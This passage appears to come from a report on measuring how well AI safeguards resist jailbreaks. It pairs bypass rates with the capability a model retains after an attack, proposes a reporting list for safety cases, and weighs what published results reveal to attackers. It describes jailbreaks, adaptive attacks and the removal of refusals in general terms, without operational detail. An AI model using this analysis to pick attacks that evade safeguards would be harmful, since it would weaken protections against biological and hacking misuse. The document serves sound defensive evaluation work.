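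Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss model with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3, several open-weight models and, on biology, human experts. It did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the others. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was similar to o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues hadn't trained the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers already have.

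OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results informed the release decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the company's "High" level of biological, chemical or hacking capability. The card also reports that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests.

More recent reports often give refusals more prominence than retained capability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. But Astra is also OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking capability. If a jailbroken Astra succeeded at a task more than about five times as often as a jailbroken Sol, an attacker would get more successes per request from Astra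 despite its stronger refusals.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives confidence intervals for refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks. It also plots how often the model withstands all *n* attempts by an adaptive attacker, which shows how the defence weakens with more attempts. The graders consider whether each answer could meaningfully help with a harmful request. However, the jailbreak section doesn't compare the answers with those of an unguarded Astra, and it tests the model without the filters used in deployment.

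Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that a helpful-only version fell well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign without human help, and that the released model continued to refuse. These results cover both capability and refusals, but they come from different versions of the model. The helpful-only result gives an upper estimate of what a jailbreak could recover, provided that version performed as well as it could.

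An evaluator could use Claude Mythos 5 as the baseline for Claude Fable 5, but would have to check that Mythos's own refusals don't lower the baseline score. Anthropic describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, the version for trusted partners, lacks the relevant blocks on high-risk work in fields such as biology and hacking. It may still refuse some harmful requests, since Anthropic reports that its successor, Mythos 5.1, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

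The table compares what these results include.

| Result | How often the safeguard failed | Capability without the safeguard | Capability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss | Yes | Yes, on tests the released model answers | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues, Claude models | Yes, for three models | Yes, on harmless questions | Yes, on harmless questions |
| OpenAI, Astra's jailbreak tests | Yes, by number of attempts | No | Only through the grading of answers |
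| Anthropic, Opus 5's influence-campaign test | Refusals only | Yes | No |

### A reporting list

The following list is a synthesis of the guidance, studies and measurement problems discussed so far, not an official standard.

| Item | What the safety case should state |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Scores for the model without safeguards, with them and after the attack, plus the best alternative the attacker already has |
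| Attack budget | Time, money, attempts, data, skill and access, including how the attacker can check answers |
| Both measurements for each attack | Bypass rate and retained capability from the same version of the attack, on the same requests where possible |
| Full curve | Results at several budgets and every attack that no other attack beats on both measurements |
| Worst case | The most dangerous attack for each kind of attacker, confirmed on new requests, and the result if attackers lose no capability |
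| Tasks | What the questions test, how they relate to the feared harm, and who or what graded the answers |
| Uncertainty | Sample sizes, intervals for both measurements and any joint score, and known errors in grading |
| Retest triggers | Changes that would make the results out of date, who watches for them and how soon the developer must respond |

To give outsiders a proper baseline, Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to let researchers use versions of their models that don't refuse requests, and Bowen and colleagues want government agencies to have the same access. These versions would be worth stealing, so Bowen and colleagues recommend strict security and limited access.

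Comparing a model only with existing alternatives can hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten open-weight releases in a row each raise the best available score by two points, every developer can truthfully report a small increase while attackers gain 20 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this concern and recommend also considering absolute capability.

The test attack's budget has to match that of the attacker in the safety case. Results from an attack costing $1 million give a cautious upper limit on what a novice with $30,000 could do, not an estimate of it. The number of attempts can matter as much as money. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking challenges. An attacker can make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention.

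A safety case should also explain how its intervals were calculated. Wallace and colleagues label the intervals on their hacking results as 95%, but say they took them from the 5th to the 95th percentile of resampled scores. That range covers 90%, so a 95% interval would be somewhat wider.

Stating exactly what counts as a bypass could also narrow public disputes. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* recounts that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 after its release, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A report that gave the requests, how useful the answers were and what other options the attacker had would let readers judge such a claim even if they disagreed about what to call a jailbreak.

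An annual test is too infrequent for safeguards that change more often. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores changed from one day to the next, which it takes as evidence that developers were modifying their safeguards. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously during deployment, for example through a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Reasonable triggers for a full retest include a new model or filter, new tools for the model to use, a jailbreak that takes less time or preserves more capability than the worst one in the report, and a better alternative that changes the baseline.

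### What published results give away

A detailed report can save an attacker work. If it lists the attacks that evade a filter, the attacker can skip those that don't. In the worked case, cutting the evasion time for 100 requests from 20 days to 10 would shorten the whole job from 30 days to 20. An attacker can also use figures for retained capability to judge how far to trust the answers. Someone who can't check a procedure would benefit from knowing that a particular jailbreak leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

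Developers and evaluators already withhold the most useful details. Zhu and colleagues describe their jailbreaks briefly but leave out the full templates. Timm and colleagues publish overall results and redact operational information. Wallace and colleagues describe their training only in general terms and didn't release the altered models. They judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the remaining risk.

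The harmful requests can be dangerous to share, even with a red team. Clymer and colleagues suggest safer substitutes, if the developer can show that the safeguards treat them the same way as the real ones. They also recommend withholding the requests from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test.

Withholding too much makes a report impossible to check. Bowen and colleagues would accept, at minimum, a public report of whether a model crosses a given capability threshold. This leaves out how close the model came to the threshold and what happens to its capability under attack. They propose that companies give the full methods and results to government institutes, which would then publish summaries. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out tiers for reporting biological safety tests.

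For a closed model, a sensible compromise is to publish both measurements for every important attack under a code name, with the budget and uncertainty, and share the methods only with the developer and a trusted reviewer. The public could then see whether an attack combines a high bypass rate with little loss of capability, without learning how to reproduce it. The developer could delay publication while it fixes a newly found weakness, as long as the reviewer sees the result immediately and sets a deadline.

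Delay helps much less with an open-weight model, so the developer should run the full evaluation before release, while it can still keep the weights private. After release, publishing how much capability the model retains once its refusals are removed gives attackers little extra help if the tools for removing them are already public, and it gives other developers a baseline for their own decisions.
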